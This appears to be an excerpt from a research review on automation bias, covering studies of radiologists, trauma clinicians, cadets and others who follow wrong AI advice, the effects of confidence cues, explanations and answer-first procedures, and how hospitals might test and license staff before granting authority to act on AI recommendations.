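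Finally, the civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap hardly matters, because recognising a wing shape does not depend on knowing about technology and most people's understanding of AI has changed little. The first reason is right about identifying aircraft but does not address how people respond to an AI adviser. Kahn and colleagues also accept that some of the cadets' greater background in AI comes from three more years of exposure to it.

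On the attitude questions, civilians who thought AI was on balance more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 26.6 percentage points, while among cadets those who disagreed were ahead by 6.9 points. The cadets may have learned this caution from West Point's teaching or from using chatbots that got things wrong. Comparing cadets who had taken the academy's AI instruction with similar classmates who had not yet taken it would separate these explanations, since both groups would have passed the same selection and answered in the same year.

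### Radiologists at different stages of their careers

A 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues offers a cleaner comparison because its 27 participants were all radiologists but differed in experience. They read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Each suggestion was a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for grading how suspicious a breast finding is. Sánchez cites the results as evidence that accuracy falls sharply when the suggestion is wrong.

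| Experience | Correct with a right suggestion | Correct with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | About 80% | About 20% |
| Moderately experienced | About 81% | About 25% |
| Very experienced | About 82% | About 46% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. The moderately experienced radiologists did little better than the beginners. When the suggestion was right, all three groups scored almost the same. A hospital that judged staff by their results with a usually correct system would therefore have trouble telling experts from beginners until the system failed.

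The table compares right suggestions with wrong ones but does not show what each radiologist would have answered alone, so we cannot calculate a correct-hold rate. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals that does include this baseline, in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy to well below what people achieved without AI. The review also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong advice more often.

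A newer study, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026), found a much sharper divide. It tested 20 radiology residents, who are qualified doctors training as specialists. Ten were in their first three years, and the other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a placement in breast imaging.

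The residents judged 15 written cases, which an LLM had drafted and two radiologists had checked. Each case came with an AI estimate of cancer risk and a sentence interpreting it. The estimate was sound in one version of each case and wrong in the other. Each resident saw only one version, and other residents saw the other, so differences in difficulty between cases cannot explain the results.

| Correct choice of what to do next | Sound estimate | Wrong estimate |
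|---|---|---|
| Early residents | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced residents | 90.7% | 89.3% |

In cancer cases, the early residents' accuracy fell from 23 of 25 judgements to 12 of 25. The wrong estimates hardly affected the advanced residents, who also seem to have recognised them. On a scale of one to five, their median confidence in the AI's estimate was 5 when it was sound and 1 when it was wrong. The early residents' confidence fell only from 4 to 3.

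This is encouraging, but it is surprising that doctors still in training resisted wrong advice so much better than the very experienced radiologists in the 2023 study. The most likely reason is that the residents could check the advice more easily. They read a written description of the scan that included the evidence against the AI's estimate, whereas a radiologist reading a mammogram first has to find that evidence in the image. The wrong estimates were also far off, differing from the sound ones by 33 to 80 percentage points, and the residents answered online without supervision, so they could take their time or look things up. Expertise may protect people much better when they can easily check the advice.

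Dusunceli Atman and colleagues' totals contradict their claim that residents often graded a finding correctly and then followed the AI's wrong plan, while the reverse was rare. When the AI's estimates were wrong, residents chose the right plan in 101 of 150 judgements and the right grade in 93. A right plan with a wrong grade must therefore have been more common than a right grade with a wrong plan, by eight judgements. The pattern they claim would mean that residents were giving in to the AI against their own reading of the evidence, as in strong automation bias.

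The study also had only ten people in each group, so one or two unusual residents could shift the results noticeably. All the advanced residents had both the breast-imaging placement and additional years of general training, so the study cannot separate the effects of the two. Neither radiology experiment shows whether experts are too slow to accept good advice. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues note that senior clinicians sometimes dismiss a correct AI alert because it conflicts with an impression they have already formed.

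AI advice may also affect how sure junior doctors are without changing what they decide. In a 2026 study by Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, ten residents read mammograms alone and then with AI. After seeing the AI's advice, they changed the category they had assigned in 9.7 per cent of readings, but their confidence changed in 19.2 per cent, usually rising. When only their confidence changed, they mostly gave trust in the system as the reason and rarely said they had looked at the finding again. Residents who gain confidence this way may find it harder to learn how good their own judgement is.

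### Training, expertise or selection

Expertise in the task itself is the best-supported protection against wrong advice. The radiology experiments compared people in the same specialty, and the 2026 study found a large difference between early and advanced residents without teaching either group about AI. Expertise could also explain the West Point result, because the cadets were much better at the task. The protection is incomplete, since even the very experienced radiologists sometimes followed wrong advice.

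Direct evidence on professionals shows that doctors can still follow wrong advice after 20 hours of training in AI. It is unknown whether the course helped them somewhat, did nothing or made them rely on the LLM more. The best reason to expect some benefit is still the older experiments by Skitka and by Bahner and colleagues, which, unlike the evidence on doctors, compared people who had different training.

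If the US Army only wants to know how often future officers from West Point will follow wrong advice on a task like this one, it doesn't need to know whether training or selection explains the cadets' results. But Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's teaching might hold lessons for training other military groups that turn out to be more prone to these errors. Those lessons would help only if the teaching produced the cadets' results. If careful selection or skill at recognising aircraft produced them, sergeants could take the same course and get no better at catching a wrong recommendation.

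## Whether changing the display or the procedure works better

An institution that cannot tell whether training, skill or selection protects its best staff can still change what all its staff see and do. Suppose a trauma doctor has two minutes to decide whether an injured child needs a blood transfusion, and a system recommends one. The hospital could try to improve the doctor's checking in four ways:

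- The doctor records a decision before the recommendation appears. Any disagreement with the system is then a reason to look again.
- The display shows how confident the system is in this recommendation, so the doctor can concentrate on checking the advice it is unsure about.
- The display flags doubtful cases. This draws the doctor's attention to a few cases instead of spreading it over all of them.
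- The display organises the information, for example by highlighting falling blood pressure, but recommends nothing. The doctor has no answer to copy and must work one out.

Confidence scores and flags help only if software can tell when the advice is likely to be wrong. The other two changes don't depend on that, but they require more of the doctor.

### A warning light from three models

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a confidence score and a flag together in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. As in the team's earlier trial of seeded errors, AI-trained physicians worked through six written cases. This time all 72 could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that contained serious errors in three of the cases.

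One group saw the advice alone. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes, and a red, orange or green light rating the advice for that case. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This is good evidence that changing the display can help professionals who already have AI training, although the true benefit could be much smaller than 7.6 points. The physicians saw both cues together, so the trial cannot show which one helped. The 7.6 points are also an average over sound and flawed advice. If the cues made no difference when the advice was sound, they raised scores by about 15 points when it was flawed. But a gain of 20 points on flawed advice and a loss of 5 on sound advice would give almost the same average. In a hospital where only one recommendation in 20 is wrong, cues with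 those effects would lower the average score by nearly four points.

Under the plan that Lahore University of Management Sciences registered for the trial, three LLMs, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the average sets the light's colour. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical tests, orange if it is above that but below 100 per cent, and green only if all three models rate their confidence at 100 per cent. For example, if ChatGPT's test accuracy is 90 per cent and two models give ratings of 100, the light turns red only if the third gives a rating below 70.

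Using several models protects against a mistake that only one of them makes. Suppose each model gives full confidence to one wrong recommendation in five. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will do so for 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008 of wrong recommendations, or one in 125. If they always make the same mistakes, the light will be green for one wrong recommendation in five. The true figure is probably in between, because models trained on much of the same medical literature are likely to share some errors. When they do, only the doctor can catch the error, and the green light gives the doctor less reason to look for it.

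The trial may also overstate how well the light would catch errors in a hospital. GPT-5.1 helped to rate advice from ChatGPT-5.1. It had a fair chance of spotting the errors that the researchers inserted, because it might never have made them itself, but it may well repeat ChatGPT's own mistakes when it rates the advice.

### How people use confidence scores

People tend to take a confidence score at face value. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) had 184 members of the public answer 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with a suggestion from a simulated AI, labelled as high, medium or low confidence. The AI was right on ten puzzles. The label was accurate on eight, with high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. It was misleading on seven and showed medium confidence on the other five.

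With accurate labels, participants' final answers were right 20 percentage points more often than their first answers, compared with only 2 points for misleading labels. Participants gave up correct answers for wrong advice more readily when the advice was marked high-confidence (0.46 on the researchers' measure) than when it was marked low-confidence (0.14). Misleading and accurate labels had the same respective scores, because a "high" label on wrong advice is misleading and a "low" label is accurate. Participants could have produced this pattern simply by trusting the label every time, though Fregosi and colleagues suggest that they may have sensed when a label was wrong.

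Other evidence suggests that people rarely notice when an AI's confidence scores are inaccurate. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), only 26 per cent of participants who saw overconfident scores recognised them as overconfident. Those shown overconfident scores misused the AI's advice 41 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for those shown accurate scores. A hospital should therefore check a system's scores against the hospital's own past cases before showing them to staff. Advice with a 90 per cent score should be right about nine times in ten.

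Everyone in Fregosi and colleagues' experiment saw confidence labels, so it cannot show whether accurate labels are better than none. The simulated AI was right half the time, while people in a pilot study were right only about 26 per cent of the time, so advice without a label might have helped too. Differences between the puzzles could also explain part of the gap, because each puzzle had the same label for everyone.

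A score is useful only if people can compare it with an accurate sense of their own ability. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) describes an exercise that helped people match their confidence to how often they were right. When they disagreed with the AI, they more often went with whichever side was more confident. Their final accuracy did not improve significantly, perhaps because the exercise had already improved their first answers.

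Showing more detail about an AI's uncertainty does not necessarily make people more careful. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people difficult medical questions and answers from an LLM, half of them wrong. When the display highlighted the words the LLM was unsure of, people agreed with it more. When the display rated each step in the LLM's reasoning, they checked the answers less through web searches and the links provided. Neither display reliably improved accuracy. People seem to have treated the ratings, which were meant to show them where to check, as a substitute for checking.

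### Explanations

Many systems try to help people judge a recommendation by explaining it. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, tested explanations with 200 people who estimated prices with an AI's help. Some saw which features had influenced the AI's estimate. The direct effect of the explanations was to make people less likely to abandon a correct judgement for wrong advice. But the explanations also increased people's trust in the AI's competence and led them to see it as more responsible for the decision, and both changes were associated with more such errors.

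Explanations can therefore raise acceptance of wrong advice by one route while lowering it by another. The researchers varied only the explanations and measured trust and responsibility, so the effects of these attitudes on acceptance are less certain than the effects of explanations on the attitudes. They found no comparable effects on acceptance of correct advice. An explanation is most useful when it points to something staff can check, such as a laboratory value, and least useful when it only makes the system sound competent.

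### Information without a recommendation

In their trauma experiment, Mastrianni and colleagues compared a display that only organised information with one that added recommendations. Clinicians watched a video in which a voice described an injured patient, and had until 30 seconds after it ended to finish their decisions. As the voice reported findings, both displays gathered them and highlighted the abnormal ones. The recommendations appeared at the end, and a quarter of them were wrong.

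| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Information alone against no AI | 1.26 | 0.79 to 1.98 |
| Information and recommendations against no AI | 1.80 | 1.21 to 2.70 |
| Information and recommendations against information alone | 1.44 | 0.96 to 2.14 |

An odds ratio above 1 means that correct decisions were more likely. Only the display with recommendations was clearly better than no AI. But it was not significantly better than the display with information alone, so the experiment does not show that a hospital must include recommendations to get the benefit. Neither display made clinicians slower.

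The recommendations cannot explain all of the fuller display's advantage. Decisions that clinicians settled before the recording ended were right 64 per cent of the time with the fuller display and 55 per cent with information alone, although the two displays were identical until then. Some clinicians changed their answers after seeing a recommendation, which affects the comparison, but too few did so to explain the whole gap. Chance or differences between cases may account for the rest.

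The late recommendations also provide an unplanned test of recording an answer first. In about a third of decisions, clinicians had already moved to the next patient before the recommendation appeared. In most of the others, they had an answer on the screen when it arrived. Mastrianni and colleagues' counts make it possible to calculate how often they changed it:

- When the clinician's answer was wrong and the recommendation was right, they switched in 15 of 66 cases, a correct-switch rate of 23 per cent.
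- When the clinician's answer was right and the recommendation was wrong, they held in 29 of 31 cases, a correct-hold rate of 94 per cent.

These clinicians were very good at resisting wrong advice but missed most of the benefit of good advice. They may have stuck to their decisions because they had already answered, although experienced clinicians might have done so anyway. Twelve said they ignored the recommendations, some because they knew nothing about how the system was trained.

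Showing the recommendation earlier would give it more influence, but in an emergency it would also make it less reliable. A radiology system can analyse a finished scan before the doctor opens it, whereas a trauma system gets its information at about the same time as the team. In roughly half the decisions, clinicians chose an initial answer before hearing the physical examination findings. A recommendation could influence that first answer only if it appeared before the system had those findings.

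### A signal to look or an instruction to act

A display can also mark a decision as important without suggesting what to do. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues tested this in chess, where a computer can identify both the critical moments and the best move. About 300 players from 55 countries, including 36 with master titles, played some games without help. In other games, they received either a prompt to pay close attention or a recommended move at critical moments.

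Both kinds of help were better than none. Players who were told the best move improved more on that move than players who were only told to pay attention, but they then made more mistakes and took longer on the moves that followed. Players who were only told to pay attention took more care over the critical move and played better afterwards. Poulidis and colleagues conclude that ready-made answers interrupted players' thinking and left them less prepared to continue alone.

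Players could also have struggled because the recommended move led to a position they did not understand, even if they were still thinking hard. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues point out in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* that a strong program picks its best move on the assumption that equally strong moves will follow, which a person may fail to find. A similar problem could arise in medicine if a system recommends a treatment that the team doesn't know how to manage.

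The signal to pay attention gave strong chess players over 70 per cent of the benefit of a recommended move, but weaker players gained less from it. A flag may likewise be enough for an experienced doctor but not for a junior one, who may not know what to do with it. The chess program's advice was highly accurate, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well people resist wrong advice. It also measured play within a game, not whether players lost skill over months.

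### The time cost of answering first

Asking people to answer before they see advice takes time in every case, including the many in which the advice is right. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested steps like this, which are called forcing functions. Mastrianni and colleagues review this research and report that delaying advice or requiring a first answer can make people accept less advice, whether right or wrong. People also rate systems that include them as less useful, so busy staff may look for ways to avoid these steps.

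Swaroop and colleagues (2024) varied when people without medical expertise saw AI advice while choosing medications. One group saw the AI's recommendation before deciding, another saw it afterwards, and a third had a mix of both, along with some decisions without AI support. Under time pressure, people who saw the recommendation first were faster than the other groups and about as accurate. Deciding before seeing the advice therefore took longer without an obvious benefit. Experts might gain more from deciding first, because their initial answer is more likely to be correct and worth keeping.

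A hospital could save time by requiring a first answer only in doubtful cases. Suppose a radiologist reads 100 scans in a shift, and recording an answer before seeing the AI's recommendation adds one minute to each. Doing this for every scan takes 100 minutes, while doing it for 20 flagged scans takes 20. But if ten recommendations are wrong and the system flags only eight of them, the radiologist will see the other two without recording an answer first. Adding ten randomly chosen unflagged scans would take another ten minutes and give the hospital some chance of finding errors the system failed to flag.

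### Comparing design with training

The experiments above do not show whether changing the design works better than training people. Every physician in the accuracy-cue trial had AI training, so the trial shows only that cues can help on top of it. Skitka's older experiment came closer to comparing the two, because she varied both the instructions and the display. Only the teaching about automation bias clearly helped. But the word "Verify" was a weak change to the display, since it appeared beside both right and wrong directives and so gave no hint about which to check.

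A better comparison would be a two-by-two trial, in which researchers randomly assign physicians to four groups. Half would take a course on judging AI advice, and the other half would spend the same time on ordinary clinical teaching. Within each half, some would see the advice alone and the rest would see it with a warning light. The scores below are invented to show how the trial would work.

| | Advice alone | Advice with warning light |
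|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clinical teaching | 60% | 70% |
| Course on judging AI advice | 66% | To be found |

With these numbers, the light adds ten points on its own and the course adds six. If the group with both scored 76 per cent, the benefits would simply add up. A score of 71 would mean the course added almost nothing once staff had the light. A score of 84 would mean each made the other more effective, perhaps because trained staff understood the light better.

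Everyone would record a first answer so that the researchers could calculate correct-switch and correct-hold rates for all four groups. Because recording a first answer is itself a forcing function, the trial would measure only what the light and the course add to it. To test the forcing function, researchers would need to leave it out for some physicians and collect their unaided answers in a separate session, as Rosbach and colleagues did with pathologists.

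The cases should include mistakes that the AI made by itself, and some cases in which the light is green but the advice is wrong. If trained physicians resisted that wrong advice better than untrained physicians who saw the same green light, the course would be worth having as protection against the light's failures. The researchers should also record how long each decision takes.

Such a trial would need more people than the accuracy-cue trial, which had 72 physicians and a margin of error of about six points either way. If scores varied by the same amount, the trial would need about 144 physicians to compare the light alone with the course alone to that precision. It would need about 288 to test equally precisely whether the two work better together, because that calculation combines the uncertainty in all four groups' scores.

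## Testing a person before granting authority

Experiments on training and design estimate how a group performs on average, but a hospital needs evidence about a particular doctor before it lets that doctor act on a system's advice. It could ask the doctor to fill in a questionnaire, sit a written test, judge on-screen cases with AI advice, or treat a simulated patient.

### What each kind of test measures

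| Method | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | What people believe about the system and themselves | Whether the beliefs are true, and whether people act on them |
| Knowledge test | What people know about AI in general or this system | Whether they use the knowledge when a case calls for it |
| Cases with AI advice | Which advice people follow and which they reject | How they behave with interruptions, colleagues and a patient in the room |
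| Full simulation | What people do in conditions close to the job | Occasional lapses, because there is time for only a few cases |

People are poor judges of their own knowledge of AI. Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, pooled three studies with a combined 2,765 participants who rated their own AI literacy and took a test of it. The correlation between ratings and scores was 0.055 (95% confidence interval −0.047 to 0.156), so self-ratings accounted for well under 1 per cent of the variation in test scores. All three studies came from one research programme and used the same family of questionnaires, so other questionnaires might predict scores better.

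A questionnaire about habits can predict behaviour. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) presents 13 items on how far people verify AI output and reflect on it. According to Verí, people with higher scores judged claims more accurately in a fact-checking task with a GPT-based tool. Those people had nothing to gain from a high score, but a doctor whose authority depends on the result has something to gain and can easily guess which answers the examiner wants.

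Knowledge tests are harder to fake, but many of them test the wrong knowledge. Bogart, Warrier and colleagues (2025) taught AI to 13 trainees in a US Navy robotics programme and reported the results in *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited*. Scores on short quizzes about the course rose significantly, but scores on a general AI-literacy test did not. An early version of that test asked which research field is a branch of AI. Someone can answer that question without being able to judge a recommendation.

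The researchers also wrote scenario questions about naval work, such as what happens to a model that predicts landing-gear failures if engineers describe past failures only vaguely. They then compared both tests with three practical tasks.

| Practical task | Correlation with general test | Correlation with scenario questions |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining one's choices | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| Training an image-recognition model | 0.43 | 0.61 |
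| Collecting a set of images | 0.51 | 0.39 |

Scenario questions did better on two of the three tasks. With ten people compared, a correlation must reach about 0.63 to pass the usual significance test, and only one correlation, at 0.70, does. The result supports writing exam questions about the job, but it is too weak to justify making them the whole exam.

### Why trust can fall while reliance stays the same

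If a hospital surveys its staff after a system makes a serious mistake and finds that trust has dropped, it can't safely conclude that they are now checking the system's advice. Suppose a nurse believes that the system is right in 95 per cent of cases and that she is right in 80 per cent. After the mistake, she lowers her estimate for the system to 85 per cent. She still thinks the system is more likely to be right than she is, so she will keep deferring to it whenever its advice differs from her own judgement.

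*Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk*, a review of earlier studies, found that drops in reported trust did not consistently lead to matching changes in reliance. One reason may be that the alternative to using AI is unpleasant. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students complained that AI made things up, reasoned shallowly and was weak at mathematics. They trusted human experts more but still relied more on AI, partly because social barriers kept them from approaching the experts. A junior doctor may likewise rely on AI over a more trusted consultant because they dread waking the consultant at night.

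Reliance can also change while trust stays the same. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024), 80 online participants judged whether images contained more blue or more orange squares. They answered, saw a recommendation from an automated aid and answered again. Over 300 images, the aid's accuracy rose from 50 to 100 per cent for half the participants and fell from 100 to 50 per cent for the rest.

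Trust ratings, collected every ten images, did not change measurably in either group. Over time, people in the first group tended to switch to the aid's answer more often, while those in the second tended to do so less often. Neither trend was significant alone, but the difference between them was (p < 0.001). Trust ratings can therefore help explain why someone followed bad advice, but they should not determine whether that person passes.

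### A simulated intensive-care ward

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) came much closer to testing what doctors do at the bedside. The researchers put 38 intensive-care physicians, one at a time, in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician saw six patients with sepsis and chose hourly doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure.

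For each patient, the physician went through the same steps:

- They examined the patient, chose the doses, rated their confidence and said whether they wanted a senior colleague's opinion.
- They saw the AI's recommended doses, said how far they agreed, and answered the earlier questions again.
- They said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out automatically.

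The last step separates a doctor who would have chosen a slightly different dose from one who thinks the patient is in danger. The researchers wrote all the recommendations themselves. Four were safe and two were unsafe, with extreme doses of one or both treatments. The first was always safe, to establish some trust.

| Response after seeing the advice | Unsafe advice (76 cases) | Safe advice (152 cases) |
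|---|---|---|
| Would stop it | 83% | 29% |
| Wanted a senior or second opinion | 57% | 36% |
| Either of these | 92% | Between 36% and 65% |

The study's abstract reports a 92 per cent rejection rate for unsafe advice and 29 per cent for safe advice, which makes doctors look better at telling the two apart than they were. Only the first figure includes doctors who just asked for help. Without them, the rates are 83 per cent for unsafe advice and 29 per cent for safe advice. If requests for help count in both, the rate for safe advice is between 36 per cent (if everyone who would stop it also asked for help) and 65 per cent (if nobody did both). Doctors had also wanted help in 40 per cent of cases before they saw any advice, so some of the apparent catches of unsafe advice had little to do with the AI.

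Even the 83 per cent figure probably overstates how often doctors would stop unsafe advice in practice. The unsafe doses were extreme, the doctors had no time limit, and they knew that nobody had yet tested the tool on current patients. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their cautious definition of "unsafe" could inflate the rate at which doctors stopped the advice.

In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse then tried up to three times, following a script, to change the physician's mind. Two physicians, both junior, reversed their decision to stop the unsafe advice. This is useful to test because someone who recognises a bad recommendation still has to hold out against a colleague who finds it reasonable.

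The simulation is a good model for an exam. It records the physician's own answer first, mixes safe and unsafe advice, accepts a call for help as a valid response, and applies some social pressure. But it estimates how physicians behave as a group. Each one saw only two unsafe recommendations, so a physician who catches half of such errors would have a one in four chance of catching both.

### How many errors a test needs

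Suppose a person has a chance *c* of catching each of the system's errors, independently of the others. Their chance of catching all the errors in a test with *n* of them is *cⁿ*. Someone who catches only half of errors would have a one in eight chance (0.5³) of passing a three-error test. If the hospital allows three attempts, their chance of passing at least once rises to about one in three.

Suppose a hospital wants 95 per cent confidence that a doctor catches more than 90 per cent of errors. It needs a test that a doctor who catches exactly 90 per cent would pass no more than 5 per cent of the time. With 28 errors, that doctor has a 5.2 per cent chance (0.9²⁸) of catching them all, which is slightly too high. With 29, the chance falls to 4.7 per cent, so the shortest suitable test has 29 errors and the doctor has to catch every one.

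This is a harsh test, because one lapse means failure. If the hospital allows one miss, it has to add the chance of missing exactly one error:

0.9ⁿ + *n* × 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹

This first drops below 5 per cent at *n* = 46. The longer test is much less likely to fail people who are good enough, and it is just as strict with everyone else.

| True share of errors caught | Passes with 3 out of 3 | Passes with 29 out of 29 | Passes with at least 45 out of 46 |
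|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | Almost never | Almost never |
| 90% | 73% | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| 95% | 86% | 23% | 32% |
| 99% | 97% | 75% | 92% |

A doctor who catches 95 per cent of errors meets the standard but will usually fail either of the longer tests. To pass most such doctors without relaxing its requirements, a hospital would need a test with far more errors to catch, so it may have to accept less certainty or a lower standard.

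A pass does not mean there is a 95 per cent chance that the person meets the standard. Suppose 100 doctors take the 29-error test, and 20 of them catch 99 per cent of errors while the other 80 catch 90 per cent. About 15 of the better doctors and four of the others will pass, so roughly one pass in five will go to someone who falls short of the standard. Good selection and training beforehand make a pass more trustworthy. Unlimited retakes make it less trustworthy, because a doctor who catches 90 per cent of errors has a 13 per cent chance of passing at least once in three attempts.

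The arithmetic also assumes that the seeded errors are typical of those the system makes. If all 29 are enormous overdoses, a pass is no evidence that the person would catch subtle ones. The test also needs separate cases for missed alarms, since Bahner and colleagues found that people who learned to doubt one function of a system did not necessarily watch the others.

Doing all this in a simulated ward would take too long. Festor and colleagues allowed about seven minutes per patient, and a third of the AI recommendations they used were unsafe. At that rate, presenting 29 errors would take 87 patients and more than ten hours. A hospital could instead use short on-screen cases, at perhaps two minutes each, to count how many errors the doctor catches, and two or three full simulations to see how the doctor copes with noise, interruptions and a persuasive colleague.

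### A separate mark for accepting good advice

Someone who rejects every recommendation will catch 29 errors out of 29 without assessing any of the advice. A single overall mark doesn't solve this problem, because the same person would score 80 per cent on a test with 40 wrong recommendations and ten right ones. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that appropriate reliance involves both good and bad advice, so a test should have a separate pass mark for each.

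The correct-switch rate is the natural basis for marking how a candidate handles good advice, because it counts only cases in which the candidate was wrong and the system was right. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a candidate switches in more than 70 per cent of such cases, an examiner needs to see them switch in nine cases out of nine, or in at least 17 out of 19. The 70 per cent threshold is only an example, and the right figure depends on the harm from ignoring good advice. That harm may be small if the advice was to order a harmless extra scan and large if it was to give an urgent transfusion.

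Examiners can't fix the number of these cases in advance, because it depends on the candidate's own mistakes. A doctor who is right alone in 80 per cent of cases would need about 45 correct recommendations to produce nine chances to switch from a wrong answer, and about 36 wrong recommendations to produce 29 chances to keep a correct one. Choosing cases that the department often gets wrong would shorten the first part of the test.

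Counting requests for help as successes creates another loophole, because a candidate could score 100 per cent by escalating every case without judging any of them. In the intensive-care simulation, junior physicians wanted a second opinion in 70 per cent of cases and senior physicians in 28 per cent. When those requests are counted, juniors stopped or escalated 94 per cent of the unsafe advice, slightly more than seniors did. The examiner should therefore record escalations separately and decide how many the department could handle on a normal shift.

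Verí calls rules like these non-compensatory, meaning that strength in one area cannot make up for weakness in another. He also suggests that some behaviours could mean automatic failure, such as giving an AI agent permission to change files during a task that only requires reading them. No study in his review compared his proposed gates with a simpler score, so an institution that adopts them should check how many good candidates fail them.

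### How reactor operators and pilots earn a licence

Nuclear power is one of the few industries where a regulator examines individual operators before they may operate the controls. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) leaves training to the plant's owner, which certifies that the applicant has completed it. According to the NRC's *Licensing Process for Operators*, the applicant also needs a medical certificate and then takes two tests.

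The first is a written examination with 75 multiple-choice questions and a pass mark of 80 per cent. Applicants for a senior licence answer another 25 senior-level questions, and must score 80 per cent overall and 70 per cent on those 25. The rule is non-compensatory, so someone who answered all 75 ordinary questions but only ten of the senior ones correctly would fail despite scoring 85 per cent overall.

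The NRC administers the second, an operating test. The applicant walks through the plant with an examiner and demonstrates their skills on the plant's simulator. Those who pass get a licence for that facility only. The NRC can attach conditions to the licence, which expires after six years or when the operator leaves the employer.

Operators are tested throughout those six years. The federal rules, as FindLaw reproduces them, require a requalification programme lasting no more than 24 months, a written examination and an annual operating test. To renew the licence, the operator submits evidence of experience, and the employer certifies that the operator is safe and competent and has completed the programme.

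Airline pilots in the United States follow a similar path under Federal Aviation Administration rules. They pass a written test and a flight test, and need a separate type rating for each model of large or jet aircraft. New pilots fly scheduled services under a check pilot's supervision before the airline releases them to normal duty. A captain with fewer than 100 hours in command of a type normally must follow stricter weather limits for landing. Airlines continue to check their pilots regularly, largely in simulators.

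### What carries over to AI advice

An operator's or pilot's licence covers a particular plant or aircraft, and approval to act on AI advice should likewise name the system, its version, the task and the kinds of case. A general certificate in AI literacy would not be enough, because it specifies none of these things.

Institutions could also copy how the NRC decides what to ask. According to FindLaw, the written examination draws on a systematic analysis of operators' duties and on sources that include reports of past events at nuclear plants. A hospital could build its test from a log of cases in which its own AI system was wrong. Someone other than the trainer should give the test, as the NRC does with the operating test, because trainers have an interest in seeing their students pass.

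Scoring has to be clear enough to withstand a challenge. In March 2014 a licensing board overturned the NRC staff's decision to deny someone a senior operator's licence. The NRC later revised its examination standards, partly to make simulator grading more objective. The current version, *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* (Scheetz, Buchanan and colleagues, 2021), sets out common procedures for examiners and plant owners. A hospital that withholds authority from a doctor based on one examiner's impression would struggle to defend that decision if the doctor appealed.

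Other parts of the model fit AI less well. A reactor simulator reproduces a plant that engineers understand in detail, and operators have written procedures for many of the faults they may face. An AI system's errors are harder to list in advance, and an update can suddenly replace old errors with new ones. An LLM may also give different answers to the same question, so two candidates could face tests of unequal difficulty. Examiners can avoid this by saving a set of the system's real answers and showing the same set to every candidate.

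A hospital with hundreds of doctors and dozens of AI tools also cannot run a nuclear-style examination for every pairing. It would do better to reserve the full test for decisions where an error could kill someone before anybody notices. Nuclear regulation is also becoming more flexible. *Navigating Nuclear* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the NRC affirmed a new optional framework for commercial reactors in March 2026, amid a wholesale revision of its regulations. Under this framework, NRC guidance covers examination programmes tailored to what each kind of operator does.

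When a system is new, nobody has experience with it, including the examiners. New nuclear reactors present the same problem, because applicants take their licence examinations before the plant has finished its initial tests. They may have to show that they can control a reactor that doesn't exist yet, sometimes without a simulator that matches it. A hospital adopting a new AI system can run it on past cases to find its typical errors, but the first staff it approves should have narrower authority than staff approved later.

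None of this proves that licensing examinations identify the safest people, because the rules only describe what regulators require. Even an old and respected test can be badly matched to the job. A hospital would have to check whether doctors who did well on its test later made fewer errors.

### Authority in stages

Authority can be granted in stages, as the new captain's stricter weather limits show. In medicine, Festor and colleagues suggest that some tools may be suitable for junior doctors only if those doctors have access to senior advice. The table extends this idea to a doctor learning to use a system that recommends treatment for sepsis. Its stages are illustrative and would need testing like any other safety measure.

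| Stage | What the doctor may do | What earns the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Practice without effect | Judges past cases, or live cases in parallel with the doctor in charge, who doesn't see the answers | Passing both marks: catching errors and accepting good advice |
| Supervised decisions | Decides for real patients, but a senior doctor approves each decision before treatment | An agreed number of sound decisions, including some that went against the system, and a pass in the simulated ward |
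| Limited independence | Decides alone in routine cases, with a senior doctor within reach | A review of decisions and requests for help, and a simulation under heavy workload |
| Full independence | Decides alone in every kind of case named in the approval | Renewal before the approval expires |

The first stage solves much of the time problem. If a doctor judges 25 cases a week and the system is wrong in five, six weeks will produce 30 errors. The hospital should start counting only after training, since the calculation assumes that the doctor's ability stays the same. It also has to set the number of cases beforehand, because the result would mean little if the doctor could continue until a lucky run of 29 catches.

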